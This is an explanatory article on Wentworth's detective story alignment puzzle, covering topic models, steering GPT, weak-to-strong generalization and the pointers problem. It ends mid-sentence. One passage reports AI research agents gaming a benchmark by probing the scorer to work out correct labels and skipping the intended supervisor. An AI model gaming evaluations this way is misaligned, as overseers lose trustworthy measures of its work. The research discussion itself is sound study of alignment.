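# John Wentworth's Detective Story Alignment Problem

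## The problem as Wentworth posed it in October 2020

The detective story alignment problem is a puzzle in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want them to. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, posted it on the web forum LessWrong on 13 October 2020 under the title *Toy Problem*. In the puzzle, someone trains a crude statistical model on a large number of books, and the model sorts them by the words they use. One of the groups consists, more or less, of detective stories. The task is to use that group to make a far better language model (GPT in the post) write detective stories. This is hard because Wentworth added the condition that the crude model's mistakes about what counts as a detective story must not limit what the final system writes.

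### The two models

Wentworth's example of a crude model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a widely used kind of topic model. A topic model takes a collection of texts and a number of topics chosen by the user, say 80, and looks for 80 lists of words that tend to turn up together. Each topic gives a probability to every word in the vocabulary, and each text is a mixture of topics. The probability that a word picked at random from book d is the word w comes out as

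p(w | d) = Σₖ θ(d,k) · φ(k,w)

where θ(d,k) is the share of topic k in the book and φ(k,w) is the probability of the word within that topic. Roughly speaking, LDA looks for the shares and word lists that make the actual books most probable. Suppose that a book is 30% a crime topic in which "alibi" has a probability of 0.002, and that "alibi" hardly occurs in the other topics. About six words in every 10,000 of the book should then be "alibi". The method is unsupervised: nobody tells the model what the topics mean, and a person reads the lists afterwards and names them.

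Wentworth's step of finding the topic that corresponds to detective stories is less tidy in practice than in the puzzle. In *The Rise and Fall of Genre Differentiation in English-Language Fiction*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2020) ran LDA with 80 topics on 19,018 short notices from the magazine *Kirkus Reviews* and judged 23 of the topics to be something like genres. They remarked that one, which began with the words case, murder, lawyer, trial and charge, could have been "detective fiction" or "legal thriller". Several topics in the same model loosely matched their idea of detective fiction.

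LDA also ignores word order. A novel with its words shuffled has the same topics as the original, so the model can't detect the plot. Ted Underwood, a literary scholar at the University of Illinois, told Caleb Garling of Priceonomics that words like "whoever" become more frequent towards the middle of detective stories, a pattern that LDA would miss.

GPT is OpenAI's family of language models, and GPT-3 was the newest when Wentworth wrote. These models are trained on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Training adjusts the model so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. To write, the model draws a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and repeats. Order and plot matter a good deal for prediction, since the last chapter of a whodunit can depend on who had the library key in the second.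 GPT-3 could not process a whole novel at once, but Wentworth's puzzle treats GPT as a source of complete books.

### Ellipses and the precision requirement

A cluster is a group of texts that resemble one another more than they resemble other texts, so finding one requires a way to measure resemblance. Sharma and colleagues, for example, counted how often each of the 2,500 most frequent words occurred in a book, rescaled the counts, and compared two books by the angle between their lists of numbers. Each book is then a point in a space, and a cluster is a region where many points lie close together.

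Wentworth explained the puzzle with pictures of such a space. The real clusters have irregular outlines. The simple model approximates each of them with a simple shape, which he drew as an ellipse, and the ellipse for detective stories leaves out some of them and takes in some books of other kinds. The complex model presumably follows the outline much more closely. What he wanted was to let the simple model identify the cluster and then to draw samples from it with the full power of the complex one. The precision requirement is the condition that the final system's notion of a detective story must not be limited by the simple model's. (Statisticians also use "precision" for the share of a classifier's positive labels that are correct, which is a different thing.)

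This would be easy if GPT had a single variable for whether a text is a detective story. LDA effectively has one, since θ gives the share of the crime topic in every book. GPT may have no such variable for the cluster a text belongs to, and Wentworth allowed that it may not use clusters at all. He thought this was most of what made the problem interesting.

He still expected GPT to contain the cluster in some form. Detective stories resemble one another, and a model that matches the text must also match that pattern. GPT should therefore contain something approximately isomorphic to the cluster, meaning a structure whose parts correspond to the cluster's parts, with small errors. This holds only to the extent that GPT matches the data. That seems a fair assumption for detective stories, because a model that could not tell a detective story from a sea story would do badly at predicting the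 last chapter of either.

Even so, the argument doesn't show where in GPT the structure is, or how someone with only LDA's word list would recognise it. Matching the data also doesn't determine how to divide them into categories. One can split the same books into detective stories and everything else, or into crime fiction and everything else, and a model that predicted every page perfectly would be compatible with both.

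Wentworth deliberately gave no full mathematical statement of the problem. He wrote that finding the right one is part of the problem, and arguably the hard part. For example, defining a detective story as any text that scores above some threshold on LDA's topic would reproduce all of LDA's errors. We could instead accept whatever a panel of readers would call a detective story, but that avoids the problem by replacing the simple model with the readers. A useful definition must specify when a structure in one model is the same cluster as a structure in another, even though the two models may share neither variables nor a measure of distance.

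### Why filtering GPT's output fails

Wentworth ruled out the obvious strategy of having GPT write books at random and keeping those that LDA puts in the detective group. Because LDA is a simple model with shortcomings, some of the books kept would not be detective stories.

Suppose GPT writes 10,000 books, of which 500 are detective stories. LDA flags 600 books, of which 450 are detective stories and 150 are something else, perhaps courtroom dramas or policemen's memoirs, so 75% of the flagged books are right. If GPT writes 100,000 books and the proportions hold, LDA flags 6,000, of which 4,500 are right, which is still 75%. Extra sampling yields more books but the same share of errors. LDA also misses 50 detective stories in the smaller run and 500 in the larger one, and these are likely to be the unusual ones, such as a story about a stolen recipe instead of a murder.

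A better GPT would not help much, because the filter doesn't use GPT's more accurate model of the genre to decide which books to keep. The filter would still pass courtroom dramas along with detective stories, though both would be better written.

One could make the filter stricter by keeping only books with very high scores. Textual Optics Lab's *Machine Learning for Genre Classification (1/2)* (2020) describes a classifier for novels whose makers preferred missing some detective novels to wrongly labeling other books "detective". In the invented example, a stricter threshold might well raise the share of right answers above 75%, but it would also lose more real detective stories. The remaining books would be those with the most crime vocabulary, so the output would move closer to the genre as LDA models it, which is what the precision requirement was meant to prevent.

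### Is detective fiction a real cluster?

All of this assumes that detective stories form a cluster. If the genre were only an arbitrary label, GPT could not contain a more precise concept of it, and a better notion would have nothing to converge to.

Underwood has tested something close to this assumption. In *The Life Cycles of Genres* (2016), he treated genres as social institutions that are made by traditions of writing and reading and have contested boundaries among scholars. So he started with groups of texts that particular readers or institutions had put together, rather than with a definition. He then modelled how similar the groups were to one another to test rival theories about how fast genres change.

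*Volume Metadata from Underwood, Distant Horizons, Chap. 2* documents the lists Underwood used in a chapter of his 2019 book. There are 89 texts from a Lilly Library exhibition on the first hundred years of detective fiction, 146 works from 1923 to 1989 that librarians had catalogued as detective or mystery fiction, and 45 earlier works with a similar tag. Smaller sets cover related or narrower genres, such as sensation novels (14) and hardboiled fiction (10). For contrast, he used two sets of more or less randomly selected fiction, with 169 volumes up to 1922 and 202 from 1920 onwards. He used several lists because they come from people with different purposes, so if the books on them turn out to be alike in their wording, one cataloguer's habits are unlikely to be the reason.

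The results support Wentworth's premise. In *The instability of gender*, Underwood and Bamman (2016) reported that the boundary between detective fiction and other genres "remains remarkably stable from 1841 to 1989", while the words that mark a character as a man or a woman changed considerably over the same period. In *The Historical Significance of Textual Distances* (2018), Underwood used predictive models to map genre labels. "Mystery" lay relatively close to the library subject heading for detectives, while two labels for fantasy lay further apart. These methods do not find a tight cluster for every genre label. Underwood told Priceonomics that Gothic fiction appears much less stable in the text.

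The genre's borders are less clear. Underwood noted that some scholars group Agatha Christie with the Newgate novel as "crime fiction". Newgate novels were stories about criminals published in the 1830s and 1840s, and Ibitson (2018) calls the term "Newgate novel" "unavoidably ill-defined", partly because the criminal's importance to the story varies. A 1909 anthology of "classic mystery and detective stories" included Dostoevsky, and Underwood left that list out of his model of detective fiction. The genre also has a long-standing division between the "cozy" style that critics associate with Christie and the "hardboiled" style of Hammett and Chandler, which *The Hardboiled Queen of the Cozies* traces to a difference between English and American ideas of the detective story.

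Genres also overlap, and how sharply they differ changes over time. Sharma and colleagues pointed out that a mystery can also be a historical novel and belong fully to both genres. They compared pairs of books that shared a genre label with pairs that did not, across 19 categories and the years 1860 to 2009. Books within a genre grew more distinct from the rest until roughly the middle of the twentieth century and less distinct by its end, although the variation among individual pairs was much larger than this trend. Their method could not track detective fiction separately from the other categories, so its boundary may have held steady while others blurred.

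Some books, then, are clearly detective fiction, while others are borderline. For the clear cases, it makes sense to speak of a real notion that a better model could capture more exactly. For a borderline case such as a Newgate novel, there may be no right answer for GPT to find, yet the 75% in the filtering example depends on a judge who can settle all 600 cases. The same evidence makes detective fiction a fairly easy test. If simple models of wording already draw the boundary well, a complex model has less room to improve on them than it would with a concept that is harder to detect from vocabulary.

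### What the puzzle stands for

Wentworth chose detective novels as a stand-in for human values, which he called conceptually tricky. The substitution helps because anyone can read a story and judge whether it is a detective story, while a system's notion of human values is much harder to inspect.

Wentworth named three alignment problems that the puzzle models. The first is how to represent a stable pointer to human values. A pointer picks out the thing a system is meant to use or pursue, and a stable pointer keeps picking out the same thing when the system's model of the world changes. LDA's detective topic is not a stable pointer, because GPT's model of text does not contain LDA topics. (Wentworth later addressed this in his work on values as the pointers problem.) The second is succession, where an AI system that already does what people want produces a more capable one and has to pass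 on its aims. In the puzzle, the simple model is the initial system and the GPT-based writer is the successor. The third is how to get a single AI's notion of human values to improve over time, as a story generator's notion of detective stories might.

Wentworth wrote that a solution would ideally give the generator a basin of attraction, a term from the mathematics of changing systems. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the same lowest point, and the bowl is that point's basin. Similarly, a good enough first notion of a detective story would improve over time until it reached the real notion. The hope is that people would not have to describe human values perfectly at the outset either, and that the system would converge to "perfect" alignment as its model of the world improved.

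Much depends on how wide the basin is, and Wentworth put no figure on "good enough". In the filtering example, with its invented numbers, the starting notion could fall outside the basin if the 150 wrongly flagged books were all courtroom dramas. All 600 flagged books would then be crime fiction, but only 450 would be detective stories. A procedure that searched GPT for the cluster containing the most flagged books would settle on crime fiction, learn its boundaries precisely, and keep producing legal thrillers along with detective stories. The *Kirkus* topic about lawyers and trials is a real starting notion with this ambiguity. A better model of the world would not correct the mistake, because crime fiction may be as real a pattern in the data as detective fiction.

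## Using the simple model's judgments: proposals of 2020 and later tests

LDA fails as a filter because its judgment of each finished book determines whether the book is kept. In the comments on Wentworth's post, readers proposed two ways to use LDA's judgments earlier and rely more on GPT. One uses LDA's cluster to choose among clusters in the complex model. The other uses LDA's word probabilities to influence GPT as it writes.

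### Matching clusters

The first proposal assumes that the complex model also sorts texts into clusters and that both models learned from the same books. The idea is to find the complex model's cluster that overlaps most with LDA's detective cluster and use it instead of LDA's. LDA's mistakes then matter only if they change which cluster is chosen. The right cluster excludes the 150 books that LDA wrongly flagged and includes the 50 detective stories that it missed.

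The choice of cluster depends on how one measures overlap. Suppose the complex model has an accurate detective cluster of 500 books and a "crime writing" cluster of 2,000, which also includes courtroom dramas and policemen's memoirs. Of the 600 books that LDA flags, 450 are in the detective cluster and 590 are in the crime cluster. If one chooses the cluster with the most flagged books, the raw overlap, the result is crime writing. A cluster of all 10,000 books would beat both, since it contains all 600.

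The usual correction is to divide the number of shared books by the number of books that are in at least one of the two clusters:

- detective stories: 450 / (500 + 600 − 450) = 450 / 650 ≈ 0.69
- crime writing: 590 / (2,000 + 600 − 590) = 590 / 2,010 ≈ 0.29

This picks the right cluster, but the method could fail with a cruder simple model. Suppose the model flags 1,200 books, of which 480 are detective stories and 1,150 are crime writing of some kind. Detective stories then score about 0.39 and crime writing about 0.56. Dividing by the size of the candidate cluster alone would put detective stories ahead of crime writing, but a cluster of ten hardboiled novels, all flagged, would score higher than both. The commenter expected the method to work if the initial notion was good enough, meaning that the simple model's cluster mostly coincides with the true one. The cruder model flags 96% of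 the detective stories, but only 40% of the books it flags are detective stories, so it falls outside this procedure's basin of attraction.

The reply in the thread was that "biggest intersection" presupposes a space, defined by some set of features or some distance, in which to measure the intersection. A more complex model probably uses different features and a different implicit distance. The numbers above avoid this difficulty by counting books in a fixed library that both models have processed, but the result then depends on which books the library holds. If it held hardly any courtroom dramas or memoirs, the detective cluster and the crime cluster would be nearly the same list, and the score could not separate them, even though GPT could still go on to write thousands of courtroom dramas.

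GPT also has no list of clusters to choose from, a difficulty the commenter raised too. Someone would have to record GPT's internal activations for each book, choose a distance measure, and decide how many clusters to look for. Those decisions determine whether detective fiction is among the candidate clusters.

### Multiplying the two models' predictions

The second proposal combines the two models' predictions, so it needs no clusters in GPT. For each possible next word, one multiplies the probabilities given by LDA and GPT, rescales the results so that they add up to 1, and draws the next word from them. The topic steers the book towards detective fiction, while GPT keeps the sentences and events coherent. After producing enough books this way, one fine-tunes GPT on them (trains it further) so that it no longer needs LDA.

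Suppose the text so far ends with "In the study he found a", and only three words are possible.

| Next word | GPT | Detective topic | Product | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clock | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| letter | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| corpse | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.06 | 0.26 |

GPT alone would most likely have written "clock". In the combination, "letter" is the most likely word, and "corpse" is more than twice as likely as under GPT alone. The commenter expected that the two contributions would need weighting. For example, squaring the topic's probabilities gives about 0.06 for "clock" and 0.47 each for "letter" and "corpse".

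The weakness is that the topic's column never changes. Its figure for "corpse" is 0.6 in the first chapter and in the last, whether or not anybody has died. By Bayes' rule, the correct calculation would be

p(word | text so far, topic) ∝ p(word | text so far) · p(topic | text so far, word)

where the last factor depends on everything written up to that point. A topic model has no such factor to offer, so the method substitutes one that depends on the single word. That substitution discards the plot. Nothing in the topic's contribution favours a clue in chapter two that explains the murder in chapter twenty. What it favours is detective vocabulary, which a courtroom drama has as well, and it would push a story about a stolen recipe towards corpses.

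GPT may make up for part of this. Once the text contains a corpse, a locked study and an inspector, GPT's own predictions should shift towards the way such stories usually continue, though they could also shift towards a murder trial. The reply to the commenter was that it would be interesting to see someone try the idea, but surprising if anything so simple worked reliably.

Zandie and Mahoor tried something very close to it in *Topical Language Generation using Transformers* (2021). They combined GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with the topic probabilities from an eight-topic LDA model, making the same substitution in Bayes' rule. Plain multiplication sometimes made the text less fluent, so they added a weight for the topic and a threshold to keep the topic from promoting words to which GPT-2 gave very low probabilities. With LDA, the output had a "topic coherence" of 0.61, compared with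 0.48 for GPT-2 alone, but slightly less variety of words.

Topic coherence is the average similarity of meaning between all pairs of words in the text. Shuffling the words would leave the score unchanged, so the experiment confirms that multiplication shifts the word choice but doesn't show whether it affects plot. The samples are also only a paragraph long. One about football, generated with a different topic model, trails off into "between their clubs Football League!"

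Results from an earlier method, the Plug and Play Language Model (PPLM), suggest that it matters where the simple model acts on the large one. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) used short lists of words to describe seven topics, such as science and religion. Before each word, they adjusted GPT-2's internal activations, rather than reweighting its output, to make the listed words more likely while keeping the text close to what GPT-2 would ordinarily write. (Steering vectors also act on activations, but in a fixed direction.) Human judges found 11.1% of plain GPT-2's passages to be on topic. Generating several passages and filtering for the best raised this to 15.8%, and adjusting the activations as well raised it to 51.7%, with little loss of fluency. In a separate comparison, 35.7% of passages were on topic with direct reweighting of the output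 and 47.8% with PPLM.

This difference is relevant to the precision requirement. Reweighting can only promote words that are on the list, whereas changing the activations also made related words more likely, so one passage steered towards science contained "question" and "philosophers" before the first listed word, "laws". GPT-2's own associations had extended the list, which was only a crude description of the topic. Still, about half of the passages were off topic, and a detective plot is harder to recognise from a paragraph than a topic like science.

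Two later methods, GeDi (2020) and DExperts (2021), went back to reweighting the output but replaced the word list with small language models trained on examples. Unlike LDA, a small language model trained on detective stories could contribute some information about how the stories unfold.

The proposal's last step, fine-tuning, raises the probability GPT gives to each word in the training books. Given enough books, the model that does this best has the same probabilities as the process that wrote them, which in the example are again 0.22, 0.52 and 0.26. GPT would no longer need LDA, but it would have copied LDA's bias. Fine-tuning would remove the bias only if training stopped short of a perfect match and GPT learned "these are detective stories" more readily than "these are books with too many corpses".

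### Training a strong model on a weak model's labels

In December 2023, researchers at OpenAI ran a large test of whether that happens. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. They call it weak-to-strong generalization when a stronger model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. In the puzzle, LDA would label books as detective stories or not, and GPT would learn from the labels.

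Their reason for optimism resembles Wentworth's argument that GPT should already contain the cluster. A strong model has presumably learned good representations of the task during its original training, so the weak model only has to bring them out rather than teach the task. Burns and colleagues cited Wentworth's hypothesis that neural networks tend to form "natural abstractions" that are easier to draw out.

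Each experiment had three steps. They trained a small model on correct labels and had it label new examples, mistakes included. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could do at best. The "performance gap recovered" (PGR) is the student's share of the possible improvement:

PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

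If LDA sorted 75% of a set of books correctly, GPT trained on LDA's labels sorted 84% correctly, and GPT trained on correct labels sorted 90% correctly, the PGR would be (84 − 75) / (90 − 75) = 0.6. The PGR would be 0 if GPT trained on LDA's labels also sorted 75% correctly.

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. Students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by very different margins. On 22 language tasks with two possible answers, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, the PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors and could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were similar in size. Students did worst at predicting which of ChatGPT's answers people prefer, the task closest to learning human values, where they usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

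Simple changes helped on some tasks, but no method worked on all of them. For the language tasks, Burns and colleagues added a term to the training objective that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the weak label. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. For chess, adding models of intermediate size helped, with each model labeling examples for the next.

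In one side experiment, they trained a simple linear classifier on correct labels to read the answer off the large student model's final activations, and it was right 72% of the time on average. After the student had trained on *weak* labels, the same kind of classifier was right 78% of the time, compared with 82% for full training on correct labels. So flawed labels can make the correct concept easier to find in the model. But training the classifier still required correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the puzzle represents.

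### Imitation of the supervisor's errors

The main objection is that a student trained to predict its supervisor's labels may learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors too. With unlimited data, a student that fits the weak labels perfectly has a PGR of zero. In alignment, the worry is that an AI system trained on human judgments would learn to predict what a human would say, even where the human is wrong.

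Burns and colleagues found that when the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose at first and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have added about 15 percentage points to the PGR compared with training to the end, but finding that moment requires the correct answers. Students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right. If a supervisor is right 75% of the time and the student agrees with it 85% of the time, the student must be repeating the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions.

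However, they also found that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to learn them. The confidence term reduced copying further, mainly on examples where the supervisor was wrong. One possible explanation is that a small neural network's errors are irregular and hard for another network to fit. Some initial experiments support this, since errors that were harder to imitate led to better generalization.

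If that explanation is right, LDA is a bad supervisor because its errors follow a simple rule based on word counts. GPT could learn to call any book full of murders and trials a detective story. Human errors may be easy to learn too. Burns and colleagues warned that future models, trained on enormous amounts of human writing, will probably be very good at predicting what people think. Their own student models had no comparable training in predicting small models, so their results could be too optimistic on this point.

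Theoretical work since then has tried to establish when a student improves on its supervisor. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) builds on an inequality from 2024:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − (misfit − ε)

Misfit is the discrepancy between the student's predictions and the supervisor's labels, and ε is a remainder. If the supervisor's error is 0.25, the misfit is 0.12 and ε is 0.03, the student's error is at most 0.16. The student's improvement thus comes from disagreeing with the supervisor, but only to the extent that the misfit exceeds ε. A student that disagreed at random would gain nothing. Such results often assume that the student can represent the correct labeling. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar bound for some tasks and advises against training the student for too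 long. It also finds that the supervisor has to be fairly accurate and that its confidence has to match how often it is right.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies systematic errors like LDA's. Most earlier studies assumed clean data, but a weak supervisor and the examples it labels often share a bias, as when most of the books about trials in a collection are detective stories. The paper proposes training the student on the weak labels and then retraining it on the examples it is most confident about. This would help if the student was unsure about the courtroom dramas, but if it had already learned LDA's rule, it might confidently mislabel them.

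### The results of 2026

The highest scores so far come from a study in which AI agents did the research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 try to raise the PGR for a pair of small open models, with 0.5 and 4 billion parameters. The models again had to predict which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

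Several of the agents' methods address imitation directly, by estimating which weak labels are wrong. One of them, which scored 0.78, estimates how error-prone the supervisor is on a given kind of example and combines this with the strong model's own answer. Suppose LDA flags a book that GPT considers only 20% likely to be a detective story. Suppose also that, for books with this pattern of confidence, LDA flags 90% of the real detective stories but also 60% of the others. The probability that the book is a detective story is then

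(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) ≈ 0.27

and the student trains on 0.27 instead of on LDA's "yes". If LDA flagged only 2% of the others, the same calculation would give about 0.92, and LDA's label would prevail.

Another method, which scored 0.75, is related to the cluster matching proposed in 2020. It keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's internal representation, for instance those whose nearest neighbours there have the same label. This avoids the objection that the two models lack a common space, since all the distances come from the strong model and the weak model supplies only labels. A courtroom drama mislabeled "detective" would be removed if GPT placed it among correctly labeled courtroom dramas, but it would stay if LDA had labeled all of those neighbours "detective" too.

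It is less clear how far these results carry over to other tasks and models. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, two tasks that the agents had not used to develop it. The second method transferred got 0.75 on mathematics and worsened performance on code. In a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes the method in that trial as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one that had scored 0.78, so the 0.97 method may never have been tested at that scale. They think the trial failed because the strong model's own preferences, as they measured them, were too weak to correct the labels.

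The agents also gamed the test. Some worked out correct labels by changing one answer at a time and watching the score, and one skipped the supervisor on mathematics because the most common answer was usually right. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Even honest entries had help that the puzzle doesn't allow, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and each time learned how close they were to the correct labels. The equivalent in the puzzle would be someone who already knows which books are detective stories grading every attempt. The method that scored 0.78 also gets the strong model's answer by asking it in words which reply is better, so it doesn't rely only on the weak labels to identify the concept.

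Wentworth wanted a system that writes books, but these students only learned to judge. One could use a student to filter GPT's books. If it flagged 520 of the 10,000 and 490 of those were detective stories, 94% of its picks would be right instead of 75%. One could also train GPT to write whatever the student scores highly, but GPT might then learn to produce the kinds of book the student still misjudges. Burns and colleagues listed their students' robustness to this sort of pressure as an open question.

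## From detective stories to human values: the pointers problem since 2020

Two months before he posted the puzzle, Wentworth asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether flawed data about what people want might be enough to align an AI system with human values. He imagined AI development continuing on its course, with more data, more computing power and whatever methods seemed to work. A system would first learn to predict the world, and people would then train it on imperfect data about their wishes. Wentworth gave this about a 10% chance of producing an aligned system.

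### Finding values inside a predictive model

Wentworth's argument starts from a simulation of every molecule in a group of people. The simulation would predict everything they do, including what they do because of their values, so in one sense it contains those values. But to give an AI system those values as a goal, someone would still have to specify which pattern among the molecules constitutes the values. Wentworth calls this specifying the embedding, and he thinks it is the hard part.

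A molecular simulation of a forest has no variable for "tree", but many neural networks have something close to one, such as a single unit or a direction in the activations of a few units. Wentworth's explanation is that "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that many different learners form because it summarises a real pattern in the world. More exactly, a natural abstraction keeps the information about a thing that is still relevant far away from it. The positions of the molecules in the bark make no difference to someone across a field, because the random motion of the air hides their effects. A system with limited capacity can't pass every molecule's position from one part of its calculations to another, so it should learn the summary instead.

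Wentworth thought that "human" is also a natural abstraction, and that the summary of a human includes values roughly as the summary of a tree includes branching patterns. He gave a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple embedding of human values.

The later training still has to make the system use that embedding instead of imitating the raters who supply the data, including their mistakes. Wentworth hoped that noise would hide those mistakes. With noisy labels, the system might score about as well by using its existing concept of human values as by modelling the raters. The data would have to be good enough to indicate human values but too noisy to reveal how the raters err. He acknowledged that such data might not exist.

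Some invented numbers help here. Suppose the system weighs hypotheses by how short they are and how well they fit, and that a model of the raters takes 50 bits more to write down than a reference to the existing concept. Suppose also that the concept predicts 90% of the labels and the model of the raters 95%. The average gain per label for the model of the raters is the difference between the two error rates' entropies:

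H(0.10) − H(0.05) ≈ 0.469 − 0.286 ≈ 0.18 bits

It makes up the 50 bits after about 270 labels, or about 4,000 if the figures are 70% and 71%. Noise therefore lengthens the window, but enough data will close it.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, had already described the underlying difficulty in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). His example is a system that learns from labeled examples which states of the world count as building a bridge. The hypothesis "whatever people labeled as bridge-building in these data" always fits the labels at least as well as the intended concept. No example can refute it, because the example would have to be labeled both positive and negative. Demski suggested that people should also judge the system's hypotheses, for instance by classifying imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything. This would require someone to explain the system's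 concepts in terms people understand.

Wentworth gave a 10–20% chance that the system ends up using a simple embedding if one exists. Multiplying by the 70% chance that one exists gives 7–14%, so he estimated 10% for the whole path. He thought it would most likely fail because people would keep whichever systems appeared to do what they wanted, and so select for the appearance. He roughly halved the odds for the long run, because the aligned system would have to align its successors and nobody could be sure that it was aligned itself. One commenter liked the general idea but thought 10% was much too high.

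### Values as functions of latent variables

In November 2020 Wentworth turned to what the embedding would be an embedding *of*. *The Pointers Problem* (2020), which takes its name from Demski's posts, starts from the claim that human values are functions of latent variables. People care about trees and about other people's happiness, and they infer both from light and sound. Wentworth modelled a person as an agent who picks the action a with the highest

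E[u(X) | do(a)]

where X stands for the variables in the person's own model of the world, u for how good the person considers their values, and do(a) for carrying out the action. The E marks an expectation, since the person doesn't know X. An AI system that wants to help should raise u itself, and the person's estimate of u is a different thing.

Wentworth's first example shows how a person's rankings can fail to reflect their values. An AI system shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. In one world, a genocide is happening in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as a peaceful one. In a few others, mass graves appear in news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. The system may then learn that people dislike mass graves in the news and prefer worlds where the killing stays hidden.

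Asking people to rank the system's possible actions instead would help only if they had an accurate model of the world that could represent those actions, and could work out the consequences. A premodern thinker's model might have no place for genetic engineering. Watching what people do isn't enough either. If someone's utility is a sum f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃, they only need to compare values of f₃. A person can therefore care about a stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking of them, but then none of the person's choices reveal how much they care.

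The other example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy and would not be satisfied with merely believing that they are. If the AI system's model contains no ghosts, the person's utility function is missing an input. The system could adopt the person's model, but then it would predict the world badly.

Demski (2021), in *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, called this the ontology mismatch problem, an ontology being the set of things a model treats as real. He found the ghost example too easy, since nobody needs to please ghosts that don't exist. In his version, almost everyone justifies honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives as ways to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy. When they learn that the ghosts don't exist, they could keep the rules, drop them, or try to work out which ones they would have adopted anyway. An AI system might predict their reaction correctly,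 but they might not trust it. A commenter objected that few of a person's values really depend on ghosts, so someone who stopped believing in them would still protect their family.

Demski's example of depression is harder to dismiss. People speak of it as one hidden condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI system models all the symptoms and how they affect one another, but has no variable for depression. It should not try to convince people that depression is cured, and it would do poor work if it used their cruder model. Wentworth favoured translating between the models. Demski doubted that a good translation always exists, and wanted the system to use models that people have reason to believe track depression well. Patients already do something like this when they trust a good psychiatrist's judgment over their own.

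A LessWrong review of Wentworth's post called the problem important but not very new, and very similar to one that de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). De Blanc's agent has a goal stated in one ontology and then adopts a better ontology. For example, a goal about the movement of atoms may have no clear meaning once the agent thinks in terms of quantum physics. De Blanc proposed looking for a map φ from the new states to the old ones and valuing each new state as U(φ(state)), where U is the original utility function.

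De Blanc tested this on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor with four positions, then learns that the corridor has five. A search program looked for the map that would let each model best simulate the other. In the best of ten runs, the new ends mapped to the old ends, the new middle position was split about evenly between the two old inner ones, and only the right end kept its value of 1, as most people would expect. But both corridors have the same simple structure, and de Blanc described the method as ad hoc and impractical for large models.

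### Where detective stories and values differ

De Blanc's agent, the puzzle and the pointers problem all require carrying a concept over from a worse model to a better one. Several parts of this are easier in the puzzle.

| | Detective stories | Human values |
|---|---|---|
| Worse model | LDA | A person's model of the world |
| Better model | GPT | The AI system's model of the world |
| What must carry over | One topic | Many latent variables, and how much each matters |
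| Access to the worse model | Complete | Behaviour and unreliable introspection |
| Does the target exist? | Mostly, despite blurred borders | Trees do, ghosts don't |
| Can people check the result? | Yes, by reading the book | Sometimes never |

The last row matters most. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth imagined paying someone to etch names on a plaque and launch it out of the solar system. The customers would care a lot whether their names were on it, but they might never find out if someone removed the plaque at the last minute. A method that succeeds on detective stories because readers can correct it would not have that correction here.

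The detective cluster could stand for either the inputs to human values or the values themselves. For example, a system could have an excellent concept of detective fiction without knowing which detective stories are worth reading. In the discussion of *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth wrote that almost everyone he had talked to had missed this distinction. He was fairly confident that the inputs are natural abstractions, because people care about trees, cars and other humans rather than quantum fields. He was much less confident about the values themselves, which vary more between cultures than the idea of a tree does. The 70% in the post is for an embedding of the values, not just their inputs.

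Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "human values". One is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after long reflection, and nobody could recognise ten examples of that. The other is whatever people use the phrase for. A system trained on human language will certainly learn this second concept, but the commenter called the usage "a horrific mess of contradictory and incoherent things". An AI system that pursued "human values" in the sense used by the average YouTube video would probably produce a lot of public displays of virtue. Learning this concept more precisely would help little, because the system would just reproduce the same contradictions more accurately.

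### Natural latents

For the inputs, at least, one can ask when a concept is sure to translate from one model to another. Wentworth and David Lorell have worked on this question under the name "natural latents". *Why Care About Natural Latents?* presents them as a way to connect a neural network's internal model with a person's. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions but may use different latent variables. They ask when Alice can be certain that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is. In the pointers problem, Alice would be the person and Bob the AI system.

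The answer involves two conditions on a latent variable Λ and two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂:

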